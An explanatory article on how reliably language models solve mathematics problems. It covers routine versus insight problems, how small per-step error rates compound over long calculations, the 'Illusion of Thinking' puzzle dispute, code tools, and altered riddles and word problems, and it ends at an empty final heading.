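# How reliably language models reason in mathematics: routine problems and problems that need insight

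## How a language model works on a problem, and what separates routine from insight

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train these programs on enormous collections of writing, including textbooks and mathematical papers, and people now use them for homework, calculations at work and research. The models solve most school mathematics correctly. On harder problems their results are mixed and have changed fast. The best score by a model on the US mathematical olympiad rose from under 5% to 98% between 2025 and 2026, but models have also failed on altered versions of famous riddles and presented invalid arguments as finished proofs. How reliable a model is depends a good deal on whether a known method solves the problem or the solver has to find a new idea.

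### From text to solution

A model handles text as tokens, which are short words or parts of words. Given a problem, it computes a probability for every possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. Nothing in this process checks that each line follows from the one before. Amjad, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, trace many errors to a mismatch between next-token training, which favours text that fits its immediate surroundings, and derivations, which must be valid from beginning to end.

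Their survey reproduces a model's answer to a word problem about two daughters who plant flowers. The model correctly sets up x + 10 = 20, finds x = 10, and divides the ten flowers between the daughters to get five each, but then gives 6 as its final answer. Much of the survey's evidence comes from models that newer ones have surpassed, so the example illustrates the mechanism but doesn't indicate current error rates.

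The reasoning trace is the text a model writes before its final answer. It helps because every token in it becomes input for the next round of computation. Once the model has written "x = 10", it can continue from there. Without a trace, it would have to get from question to answer in very few rounds. Researchers first obtained traces by asking models to work step by step, a technique they call chain of thought. Current models produce them by default on hard problems, often at great length, with abandoned attempts and fresh starts. The trace is still generated text, and Amjad and colleagues consider it uncertain whether the trace faithfully reflects how the model reached its answer.

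A later stage of training, called training on checkable answers, is a major reason models write long traces. It is reinforcement learning (adjusting a program according to a reward) in which the reward comes from an automatic check of the answer. For example, the developer takes a problem whose stored answer is 80 and has the model write sixteen attempts, five of which end in 80. The training procedure then changes the model's internal numbers to make text like those five attempts more probable. If one of the five reached 80 through two errors that cancelled out, it still gets the same reward as the other four, because the check covers only the answer.

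Many systems also give the model tools, such as a way to run code. The model writes a few lines, another program runs them, and the system adds the output to the text the model continues from. This helps a lot with arithmetic, because the code does the multiplying.

In a final-answer problem, the grader checks only a short result, such as a number or a formula. In a proof problem, the grader judges whether the whole argument is valid, so a correct conclusion is not enough if the argument is broken. A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean, where every step obeys explicit logical rules and a program called the kernel checks each step. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) explains that the model usually proposes steps and the kernel verifies them, though the kernel can confirm a proof only of the statement as someone has written it in Lean.

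### A coat and a chessboard

A problem is routine if the solver already knows a method that solves it, however many steps the method takes. For example, a shop raises the price of a coat by 20% and later takes 25% off the new price. The coat now costs 72 euros. What did it cost at first?

Anyone who has learned percentages knows what to do. The 20% rise multiplies the price by 1.20 and the 25% discount multiplies it by 0.75, so together they multiply it by 0.90. The original price is 72 divided by 0.90, which is 80 euros. A student may well get this wrong, for instance by subtracting 20 from 25 and treating the change as a 5% discount, but can correct the mistake by applying the taught method properly.

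An insight problem is one that known methods cannot solve until the solver finds an idea that the problem statement does not suggest. The philosopher Max Black posed a famous example in 1946. It starts with a 64-square chessboard that has two diagonally opposite corner squares removed. Can 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, cover the 62 squares that remain?

Counting squares does not decide it, since 31 dominoes cover exactly 62 squares. Someone who starts laying dominoes will fail, and the failures will not reveal whether some other arrangement would have worked. The argument that settles the matter uses the colours of the board:

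1. Neighbouring squares have different colours, so every domino, wherever it lies, covers one white square and one black square.
2. Thirty-one dominoes would therefore cover 31 white squares and 31 black ones.
3. To walk from one corner to the opposite corner takes seven steps along and seven steps up. Each step changes the colour, and fourteen changes lead back to the colour at the start, so the two missing corners have the same colour.
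4. The full board has 32 squares of each colour. The cut board has 30 of one and 32 of the other, and no arrangement of 31 dominoes can cover it.

Each step is easy, but it is hard to think of colour, because colour has no bearing on how dominoes fit together and the question does not ask about it. In *Creative Solutions to Problems* (1999), the computer scientist John McCarthy defined a creative solution as one that involves concepts absent from both the statement of the problem and the general knowledge surrounding it. The chessboard is his example. He also warned against equating creativity with difficulty, although the two usually go together.

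The problem can also be solved without the colouring, which makes it unclear what it means to say that a problem "needs" a particular insight. The mathematician Shmuel Winograd found a proof that uses only odd and even numbers. The top row of the cut board has seven squares. Horizontal dominoes cover them in pairs, so an odd number must be covered by vertical dominoes that extend into the second row. That leaves an odd number of the second row's eight squares, so an odd number of vertical dominoes must extend into the third row, and so on down the board. The total number of vertical dominoes is therefore the sum of seven odd numbers, which is odd. The same argument on the columns shows that the number of horizontal dominoes is also odd. The two totals must add up to an even number, but covering the board would take 31 dominoes.

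In a later note to his memo *A tough nut for proof procedures* (1964), McCarthy recalled that Winograd called this proof "non-creative" because it brought in no extraneous idea, and that a contest followed to find the least creative proof. Tracking odd and even numbers row by row is arguably an idea too. A solver who knows standard matching algorithms needs no idea at all, because these algorithms decide whether dominoes can cover any given set of squares. For a model that can write and run such a program, the problem is routine.

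### Length and insight vary separately

Routine problems and problems that need insight can each have long or short written solutions, so the length of a solution doesn't show whether a problem is hard or needs insight.

| | Routine | Insight |
|---|---|---|
| Short | The price of the coat | The cut chessboard |
| Long | The product of two twelve-digit numbers by hand | Fermat's Last Theorem |

Multiplying two twelve-digit numbers by the school method takes 144 one-digit multiplications, plus many additions and carries. One wrong carry makes the result wrong. A person who makes that mistake lacks concentration or paper, but still understands the method. The same is true of a model that loses a digit in a long trace, and a calculator fixes the problem. An examiner who sees only the wrong product therefore can't judge the model's insight from it.

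Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. In *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026), Silvère Gangloff, a mathematician at the University of Ostrava, credits Gerhard Frey with proposing to build a particular elliptic curve, a type of curve with a rich theory of its own, from a supposed counterexample. Kenneth Ribet proved that this curve would lack modularity, a property that mathematicians had conjectured for all curves of its type. Andrew Wiles, in part with Richard Taylor, then proved enough of the conjecture to rule out the curve, and therefore the counterexample. Frey's proposal fits in a paragraph, but the proof it made possible runs to well over a hundred pages and contains further ideas.

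Separate dimensions can still affect one another, since a missing idea can turn a short problem into an impossibly long one. McCarthy put the chessboard problem into formal logic as a challenge for automatic provers. Later work showed that resolution, a standard mechanical proof method, needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the board, while the colouring argument stays four lines long for any even size.

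### The distinction in education and psychology

Researchers drew similar distinctions well before language models existed. In mathematics education, Johan Lithner's *Principles for designing mathematical tasks that enhance imitative and creative reasoning* (2017) separates algorithmic reasoning, the main form of imitation in school, from what he calls creative mathematically founded reasoning. In algorithmic reasoning, a student applies a procedure that a teacher has given or that the student recalls. Lithner uses "algorithm" broadly to mean any sequence of instructions that can be fixed in advance, with no step depending on new information or a new decision. Because the steps are fixed, the procedure is fast and reliable, and a student can carry it out without understanding it.

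Creative reasoning has to meet three criteria. First, the student produces a line of reasoning that is new to them, or rebuilds one they have forgotten. Second, the student supports the choice of strategy and the conclusion with arguments. Third, those arguments are based on the mathematical properties of the things involved, as the domino argument is based on the fact that neighbouring squares differ in colour. Lithner does not require the task to be difficult, so his category is wider than that of insight problems. For example, a pupil may construct a method in small, fairly obvious steps.

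School offers little practice in constructing a method. Lithner cites a study of common textbooks from twelve countries in which students could solve 79% of the tasks by imitating a given procedure and another 13% by making minor changes to one, while 9% required them to construct a method. A language model trained on similar material learns from far more examples of worked procedures than of newly constructed methods, although a sample of textbooks can't show the exact proportions in a model's training data.

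In *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987) tested whether people can feel a solution coming. Every 15 seconds, participants marked a line from "cold" to "hot" to show how close they felt to the answer. The first experiment compared five puzzles that earlier authors had described as insight problems with five multistep puzzles, and 19 of its 26 volunteers gave usable ratings. The second compared insight puzzles with high-school algebra problems. Of its 73 psychology students, 39 gave usable warmth ratings and 48 gave usable predictions of their own success.

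On algebra problems, the ratings climbed gradually in the last minute before a correct solution, while on insight problems they rose little until the answer arrived. The researchers correlated the type of problem with the steepness of the rise, on a scale from −1 to 1 where zero means no relation. They got 0.26 or 0.23 in the first experiment, depending on how they measured the rise, and 0.35 or 0.32 in the second. These correlations are modest, and many cases didn't fit the pattern.

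The predictions differed more sharply between the two kinds of problem. Before starting, each student in the second experiment ranked five problems by how likely he or she was to solve them. The ranking's correlation with later success was 0.40 for algebra and 0.08 for insight problems, the latter statistically indistinguishable from zero. The students expected to solve 73% of the algebra problems and solved 55%; they expected to solve 59% of the insight problems and solved 34%. The whole group's success rate on each problem predicted an individual's results far better than the individual's own ranking did, with correlations of 0.60 for algebra and 0.77 for insight problems.

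Metcalfe and Wiebe admitted that they had no firm criterion for choosing their insight problems. They proposed one based on their finding: if a person's warmth stays flat and then jumps, the problem is an insight problem for that person. This has not worked well as a general test. In *Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving* (2016), 51 people watched videos of magic tricks, tried to work out how they were done, and said whether each solution had come by insight. Insight solutions were more often correct and people were more confident in them, but warmth ratings did not differ between insight and non-insight solutions.

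### Routine for whom?

The qualification "for that person" holds up better than the warmth test. Lithner also classifies school tasks relative to the student. A student who already knows how to solve linear equations can solve 3x + 4 = 19 by imitation, while one who does not may have to construct a solution. The chessboard problem also depends on the solver. In one experiment, chess players solved it more often than non-players and reported a weaker feeling of sudden discovery, but they struggled about as much as non-players on another insight problem.

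This dependence on the solver is the main difficulty in applying the definition to language models. The colouring argument has been in print for about seventy years and appears on many web pages, including Harvey Mudd College's *Dominoes on a Chessboard*, which gives teachers tips for presenting it, so a web-trained model's training data almost certainly includes it. The chessboard problem is then routine for the model, perhaps more so than a coat problem with unfamiliar prices, and a perfect answer is very little evidence that the model could have found the idea itself.

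To control for prior knowledge, Metcalfe and Wiebe dropped a problem from a student's set if the student already knew it or saw the solution at once. Examiners of language models can't do this as easily because developers seldom publish their training data, so they need controls for contamination, the presence of test problems or their solutions in that data. Lithner leaves aside the recall of memorised proofs because it is uncommon in school, but it is one of the first explanations to consider when a model solves a problem.

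Some problems fall between recall and discovery and are harder to classify. An example is whether a knight can start in one corner of a full chessboard, visit every square once and finish in the opposite corner. It can't, because opposite corners are the same colour. The knight changes colour with each move and the tour takes 63 moves, an odd number, so it must end on the other colour. A solver who has learned from the domino problem to look at the colours of the squares will find this proof quickly. Once learned, an idea becomes a method, so the more a solver reads, the fewer problems require insight. Nobody has a precise rule for how different a new problem must be before applying an old idea to it counts as insight again.

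### One ability or several

Gangloff thinks that even a well-chosen set of insight problems would measure only part of mathematical creativity. He distinguishes four ways in which mathematicians have arrived at new concepts:

- Reflexive mathematics turns an existing practice into an object of study. Alan Turing did this in 1936 when he made a formal machine out of a clerk who follows a rulebook.
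- Analogical mathematics imports a structure from the sciences. Andrei Kolmogorov and Yakov Sinai took entropy from physics and used it to tell abstract dynamical systems apart.
- Problem-driven mathematics produces concepts in the course of solving a given problem. Some such problems ask only for an example or a construction. Others force a new theory, as when Évariste Galois explained which equations have solutions in radicals by attaching a group of permutations to each equation.
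- Bridging connects distant areas. Sometimes both sides already have quantities that one can compute and compare, and sometimes a mathematician has to build the connection from nothing.

Another distinction is independent of these four. Mathematicians may make a conjecture because they noticed a pattern, as with the Collatz conjecture, which generalises from many computed sequences of numbers. Or they may pursue a claim because it would imply something else they want to prove, as modularity did for Fermat's Last Theorem.

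Gangloff argues that skill in one of these modes probably does not carry over to another. He says current models recombine known moves and search among them, which works when the kind of object they are looking for is fixed in advance, such as a larger set with a stated property, but fails when someone must first invent the kind of object. He therefore wants test designers to report results for each mode separately. The chessboard and most competition problems belong to the problem-driven mode, since another person has already posed the question, so a high score on them does not measure skill in the other three modes.

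Gangloff presents his account of what models do as a conjecture from the pattern of their successes. He considers the objection that recombination may have no such limit, and that more computing power, better search or more training could reach the modes he calls closed. He replies that a more thorough search covers the same space of candidates without enlarging it. He knows of no case in which scaled-up search alone produced a new basic concept, but he calls his claim a bet he could lose. The bet will be hard to settle because, as he concedes, every new definition consists of older pieces at some level, and mathematicians can tell that a concept is new only by what they later do with it. A sceptic could therefore go on describing a machine's discovery as recombination for years after it appeared.

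## How small error rates add up over many routine steps

A solver who knows the right method can still fail at a routine problem, because a long method gives many chances to make a mistake. When multiplying two twelve-digit numbers, for example, a solver who gets each of the 144 one-digit products right 99% of the time has only about a 24% chance of getting them all right.

### The basic model

Let p be the probability that a single step is right. If the steps do not affect one another, two steps are both right with probability p × p, and n steps are all right with probability pⁿ. If the solver also never corrects a mistake, one wrong step makes the result wrong, so pⁿ is the probability that the result is right.

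| Accuracy per step | 50 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 61% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 99% | 90% |

A solver needs to be right about 99.9% of the time on each step to succeed 95% of the time over 50 steps. On a test of single steps, 99% and 99.9% accuracy look almost the same. Over 100 steps, a solver with 99% accuracy per step fails most of the time, while one with 99.9% accuracy rarely fails.

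In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculate how many steps a task can have before the chance of success drops to a chosen level s. Solving pⁿ = s gives n = ln(s)/ln(p). For a 50% chance of success, n is about 69 at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%. Cutting the error rate tenfold allows tasks about ten times longer, so they argue that benchmarks made of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is.

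### Adding repair

Real solvers check their work. Let e be the error rate per step and c the share of errors the solver fixes before the next step uses them. The remaining error rate is e(1 − c), so the chance of getting all n steps right is (1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ. With e = 1% and c = 90%, one step in a thousand stays wrong, and the chance of success over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that checking never makes a correct step wrong. It also assumes that all errors are equally easy to catch, though a solver who misreads a digit once may well misread it again.

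A solver may also recover later, after building on a wrong result. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, included this possibility in a mathematical argument that language models must fail on long calculations. Let b be the chance that a step brings a calculation that has gone wrong back to the right state. The probability of being right after n steps is then

sₙ = (1 − e)sₙ₋₁ + b(1 − sₙ₋₁),

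which settles at b/(b + e) as n grows. Dziri and colleagues assume that b is tiny, because a wrong intermediate number rarely leads to the right answer by luck, and success then falls towards zero. But if the model goes back over its earlier lines, recovery no longer depends on luck. With e = 1% and b = 9%, success levels off at 90% however long the task is. The argument therefore shows what happens without effective checking, and it can't show that effective checking is impossible.

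The researchers ran their experiments before models routinely wrote long reasoning traces. In 2023, GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time. The researchers also trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication examples. It became nearly perfect at multiplying numbers of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples included the intermediate steps.

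To find where the calculations went wrong, Dziri and colleagues compared each intermediate result with the correct one. Sometimes the model got an operation wrong even though the inputs were right. More often, it performed a correct operation on a number that was already wrong, so one early error could make the rest of a long calculation wrong. When the model multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit number, 82.3% of its correct final answers came with at least one error in the working, possibly because it had memorised the products.

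### Why the steps are not independent

Dependence between errors can make long tasks either harder or easier than pⁿ predicts. Suppose a model makes one error per 100 steps on average. If the errors are independent, 37% of 100-step runs have none. But if the errors are clustered, so that one run in ten has ten errors and the rest have none, the average is the same and 90% of runs succeed. This could happen if most errors came from an occasional misreading at the start.

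When the error rate rises during a run, the model fails more often than its early steps suggest. At a constant error rate of 0.1% per step, a model should complete 100 steps without an error about 90% of the time. If the rate starts at 0.1% but climbs steadily to 2% by the last step, the model will succeed only about 35% of the time, and a test of the first few steps won't reveal the problem.

Sinha and colleagues found such a rise in an experiment that removed any need to plan. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn. But without a reasoning trace, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the smaller models, fell below 50% success within 15 turns.

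Long inputs alone might lower accuracy, so the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with histories that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors a history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Very large models were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but even they were less accurate after a faulty one. A plausible reason is that next-token training rewards text that resembles what came before, so after a series of wrong totals, a model may produce another.

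Models that wrote a reasoning trace at each turn did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their training may favour success on the task over continuing the pattern. The experiment also removed the traces from earlier turns, so the models may have had less of their old work to copy.

In another test, Sinha and colleagues measured how many additions a model could do in one turn while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, accuracy per step would be about 99.99% for GPT-5 and 99.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A difference of less than 0.2 percentage points would then account for an eighteenfold difference in the number of additions. The task is easier than many long calculations, however, because a model can add the numbers in any order or in groups.

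Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, report that a formula with independent errors fits their data badly. They propose that small errors build up in attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next one. The output stays correct until the accumulated error crosses a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers: r, which measures the noise, and q, which counts the directions in which a mistake can plausibly go. When q is 2, the accuracy on a task of length c is

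1 − exp(−1/(rc²)).

With r = 0.0001, this gives 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. Independent errors that also gave 63% at length 100 would give 80% at length 50 and 40% at length 200. Accumulating noise therefore produces near-perfect results at short lengths and then a steep drop, which an observer could easily mistake for a sudden loss of ability.

The researchers tested the formula on eight tasks, including multiplication, with about 200,000 prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. It fitted well in most cases but failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, until the prompt forced the model to use one particular procedure. A good fit does not establish the cause, and a different assumption about how fast the noise grows fitted about as well. Changing the prompt gave more direct evidence. Flash multiplied better when the prompt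 labelled every digit with its place value than Pro did with a plain prompt, so Flash could evidently do the arithmetic once it was easier to keep the digits apart.

### Errors on elementary problems

Small changes in accuracy per step matter so much that we need to know whether a model is 99% or 99.9% accurate on easy problems. Many benchmarks can't show this because some of their official answers are wrong. If 2% of the official answers are wrong, a perfect solver scores 98%, and a reader may attribute the missing 2% to noise in the test.

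To address this, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, revised examples from fifteen popular benchmarks to minimise wrong answers and ambiguous wording, creating what they call platinum benchmarks. The leading models of early 2025 still failed on some simple tasks, including elementary-school word problems, and the failures followed patterns. This is a further reason to doubt that errors are independent, because a model with a systematic weakness will fail again whenever the same kind of step comes up.

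Models also become less reliable at easy arithmetic when it is part of a longer problem. In *A Fragile Number Sense* (2025), Rahman and Mishra gave five models 100 problems in four equal sets: basic arithmetic, more advanced operations, checking whether numbers are prime, and the Game of 24. The game is to make 24 from four given numbers using the four basic operations. For example, 2, 4, 6 and 6 give (6 + 2 − 4) × 6. Every model scored at least 86% on basic arithmetic, but scores on the game ranged from 11% to 73%.

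The researchers repeated the game in June 2025 with three reasoning models and forbade them to use code. o3 scored 85% on the easier puzzles and 22% on 25 harder ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 86% and 65%, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 62% and 32%. The most common mistake was declaring that a puzzle had no solution, and a model that had done so once became more likely to do it again. This resembles the effect of a faulty history in the running-total experiment, although here it appeared in models that write reasoning traces.

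Rahman and Mishra conclude that the models lack number sense, the feeling for numbers that guides a person's search. The scores alone can't establish that. The game is routine because four numbers allow at most 7,680 combinations of order, operations and brackets, and a player can try them all. But doing so in text takes a very long time. A low score can come from a poorly guided search, mistakes along the way or giving up early, and 25 puzzles are too few to separate these causes.

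### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The same difficulty of interpretation lay behind a much larger argument in June 2025. Researchers at Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could increase gradually:

- Tower of Hanoi has n disks of different sizes on one of three pegs. The player moves the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
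- Checkers Jumping has n red and n blue pieces in a row with one gap. The player swaps the two colours by slides and jumps, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- River Crossing has n actors and their n agents, who must cross in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless his or her own agent is there too.
- Blocks World asks the player to rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

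The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and they had no tools. The researchers analysed 25 answers per model for each size of puzzle. Accuracy declined as the puzzles grew and then dropped to nearly zero. On Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. Near the point of collapse, the reasoning traces became shorter, although they were well below the length limit. Stating the solution method in the prompt did not help on either of the two puzzles where the researchers tried it. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

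Lawsen (2025) argued within days, in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, that the experiments were at fault. The most damaging objection was that River Crossing with a boat for three has no solution for six or more pairs, yet the original study had counted failures on those instances against the models. This objection is correct, and Shojaee and colleagues restricted the revised version to fewer than six pairs. They also pointed out that the models had mostly failed from three pairs onwards, and that the three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 moves, so the impossible instances do not explain the collapse.

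Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, did much better on the solvable instances. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave it ten attempts at each. The model reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat for four and had little trouble with a boat for two. Its hardest case was five pairs with a boat for three, where very few sequences of crossings work. The early failures were therefore specific to particular models, and solution length was a poor guide to difficulty.

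Lawsen's second objection was that long solutions exceed the models' output limit. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for 12 disks but not for 13. This is a fair criticism of the largest puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues removed sizes above 12. But it can't explain a collapse at eight disks, where the full list of moves takes roughly 2,500 tokens. In the corrected version, Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that the models stop early on their own. One model had broken off a solution "to avoid making this too long".

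Two findings suggest that early stopping is not the main cause. Shojaee and colleagues checked every move with a simulator, and in eight-disk puzzles the first wrong move typically came around move 40. A model that only stopped early would leave a correct but incomplete list. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, with each request starting from the position it had reached, and it still failed consistently on puzzles with about eight or more disks.

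Random choice of tokens does not explain the collapse either. When Shojaee and colleagues set DeepSeek-R1 to choose the most probable token every time, it collapsed at eight disks. With the usual random choice, it solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine. A constant error rate also does not fit the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on five disks, which take 31 moves. If a typical first error at move 40 meant that one move in forty was wrong, a model would complete those 31 moves less than half the time.

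The collapse was therefore real for these models, but its meaning is less clear. Sinha and colleagues attribute it to errors in execution, since the models begin with the correct plan and follow it for many moves. Raju and Netrapalli tested this explanation on a ten-disk version of the puzzle. They shuffled the disks' labels to rule out memorised solutions and supplied a simple rule for choosing each move. Accuracy collapsed in the same way as the number of requested moves grew, and it followed their curve for accumulating noise. A model's failure to carry out a procedure it has been given can still be called a failure of reasoning. But Tower of Hanoi is a routine problem, so we can learn little from the result about whether a model can find a new idea.

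Later work studies recovery from errors and tests newer models. *LEAD* (2026) uses Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping, with the best strategy given in the prompt. The model writes both the move and the resulting position, which separates a bad choice of move from a mistake in updating the board. In one condition, the model sees only the current position and gives a single move, so earlier mistakes in the text can't influence it, though it can still start from a position that is already wrong.

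*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to nine puzzles and tests models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. It describes how errors on Tower of Hanoi compound until the model can no longer keep track of the disks. In contrast, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports an error-free solution with twenty disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Under the basic model, an even chance of finishing would require fewer than one error in 1.5 million moves. Flawless runs of that length are much easier to explain if the system around the language model catches errors than if the language model almost never makes them.

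### What running code fixes

The simplest way to avoid thousands of error-prone steps is to have the model write a program. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. In a small number of trials, they answered with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. Running such a program produces all 32,767 moves, so the model's own work no longer grows with the number of disks. Writing a program also works for the twelve-digit product and the Game of 24.

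Shojaee and colleagues reply that this shows little about reasoning, because standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data. They compare the model to a student who uses software in an exam on integration. The comparison is fair if the aim is to study what a model can do unaided. Someone who only needs the correct product has no reason to forbid tools, and should judge the model and its tools together.

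A computer runs the code a model writes even when that code sets up the problem incorrectly. In the coat problem, a model that treats the 20% rise and the 25% discount as a single 5% discount will write 72 / 0.95. The computer correctly calculates this as 75.79, and will get the same result every time it runs the program, but the coat cost 80 euros.

A second program can help if it tests the answer against the word problem. Raising 75.79 by 20% and then taking off 25% gives 68.21 euros, not the 72 in the problem. The check catches the error because it follows the price changes in order instead of reusing the formula. If the model has misread the problem, both programs may contain the same mistake, and the check would then miss it.

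In River Crossing with six pairs, there are at most 8,192 arrangements of people and boat, so a correct program can search them all and show that a three-person boat is too small. But the rule about agents also applies in the boat, so a program that checks only the two banks may return a crossing that the puzzle forbids. Sinha and colleagues add that some reasoning is too loosely defined to turn into a program, and that the model must still execute reliably to choose and call the right tool.

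## When a familiar-looking problem has been changed: riddles and altered word problems

A model can easily misread a problem that looks like a famous one, and running code can't help if it does. To study this, researchers take a problem that is common on the web, change a few words, and see whether the model's answer changes as it should.

The usual explanation of the failure starts from how a model produces text:

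1. Most of the words in the prompt also occur in a well-known problem, which the training data contain many times along with its solution.
2. The most probable way to begin an answer is therefore the way that solution begins. The changed words count against it, but they are few.
3. Once the first lines of the known solution are in the text, they make its remaining lines more probable.
4. If nothing in the text leads back to the changed words, the model finishes with the right answer to the original problem and the wrong answer to the one in the prompt.

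Researchers infer these steps mainly from the answers models give, because they seldom observe the computation itself.

### The Monty Hall problem with transparent doors

In the original Monty Hall problem, a car is behind one of three closed doors and a goat is behind each of the other two. The player picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door, always one with a goat, and lets the player switch to the remaining closed door. Should the player switch?

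The standard answer is that the player should switch. A blind first pick finds the car one time in three. The host can show a goat whatever the player picked, so showing one does not make the first pick more likely to be right. Two times in three, the car is behind the other closed door, so switching raises the chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3.

Now suppose the doors are transparent. The player wants the car, sees it behind door 1 and picks that door. The host opens door 3 and offers door 2. The player should stay, because they can see a goat behind door 2. The standard argument fails at its first step, which assumes a blind pick with a 1/3 chance of being right. Here the chance that the car is behind door 1 is 1, and the player learns nothing new when the host opens door 3. A model that recommends switching "because it raises the chance to 2/3" has reproduced an argument that is valid only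 when the player can't see behind the doors.

The correct answer to the Monty Hall puzzle with transparent doors depends on the exact wording. If the puzzle does not say where the car is, the solver should look first and then take the door with the car. A grader who accepts only "stay" would mark that answer wrong.

Altered riddles like this one are routine problems, and usually easier than the originals. A model that fails on one has used the method the problem appears to need, when a simpler one would have worked, so the error doesn't necessarily come from failing to find an idea.

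### New names and numbers

If only the names and numbers change, the usual method still works, so a solver who knows it should do as well as before. A solver who has only memorised the answer should do worse.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular collection of grade-school word problems, into templates. They filled each template with 50 different sets of names and numbers to make 50 parallel tests of 100 questions each. They also made a version that adds an irrelevant fact to each question. The table gives the results for five of the 25 models they tested.

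| | Original questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant fact added |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |

Most models did better on the original questions than on a typical new version, as one would expect if some of the originals had been in their training data. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. But GPT-4o's score hardly changed and o1-mini's rose slightly, so even in 2024 the drop mostly affected smaller models.

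Some of the drops may also be due to chance. On 100 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 85% can easily score anywhere between 78% and 92%. Desi Ivanova and colleagues reanalysed the results with a different statistical test and found no significant drop. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that this follows from the critics' assumptions but don't share those assumptions.

A later test, RV-Bench, used harder questions. For *Benchmarking LLMs’ Mathematical Reasoning with Unseen Random Variables Questions*, Hong, Wu and colleagues wrote small programs that generate new versions of 115 problems from MATH, a collection at the level of high-school competitions, and 115 from the programming site LeetCode. Each program produced five versions, for 1,150 questions in total. The paper appeared at the 2026 AAAI conference, but the newest models it tested were o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Accuracy was 4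 to 16 percentage points lower on the new versions than on the originals. On the MATH problems, o3-mini fell from 97.4% to 92.5% and DeepSeek-R1 from 100% to 92.5%.

The errors were concentrated in a few problems. DeepSeek-R1 solved all five versions of 85% of the MATH problems, but would have done so for only about 68% if its mistakes had fallen at random. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini each had seven problems where they solved the original but at most one of the five new versions.

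Some of these failures may come from the test itself. One original problem has a right triangle with legs 10 and 24, so the hypotenuse is 26 and the answer is 5/13. In a new version with legs 16 and 10, the hypotenuse is √356 and the expected answer is the rounded decimal 0.85. The grading program required an exact match, so a correct answer in another form would have counted as wrong. However, Hong and colleagues controlled the difficulty of the numbers and found no significant rise in calculation errors.

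Changing the numbers in a question can affect accuracy even when the question has no famous original. In *Alice in Wonderland*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024) told models that Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and asked how many sisters Alice's brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. Averaged over several prompts and sets of numbers, GPT-4o answered correctly 65% of the time and Claude 3 Opus 43%. Most other models scored below 20%.

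Accuracy depended heavily on the numbers in the problem, which the averages don't show. GPT-4 was almost always right when Alice had four brothers and one sister, and almost always wrong when she had four sisters and one brother. The most common wrong answer was M, the number of sisters stated in the problem.

The researchers changed only the final question to find out whether arithmetic or family relations caused the trouble. When they asked how many girls there were in total, the answer was still M + 1, and nearly all the models got it right. This showed that the models could do the addition and count Alice as a girl, but failed when they had to work out the family relations from her brother's position.

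### Facts that do not matter

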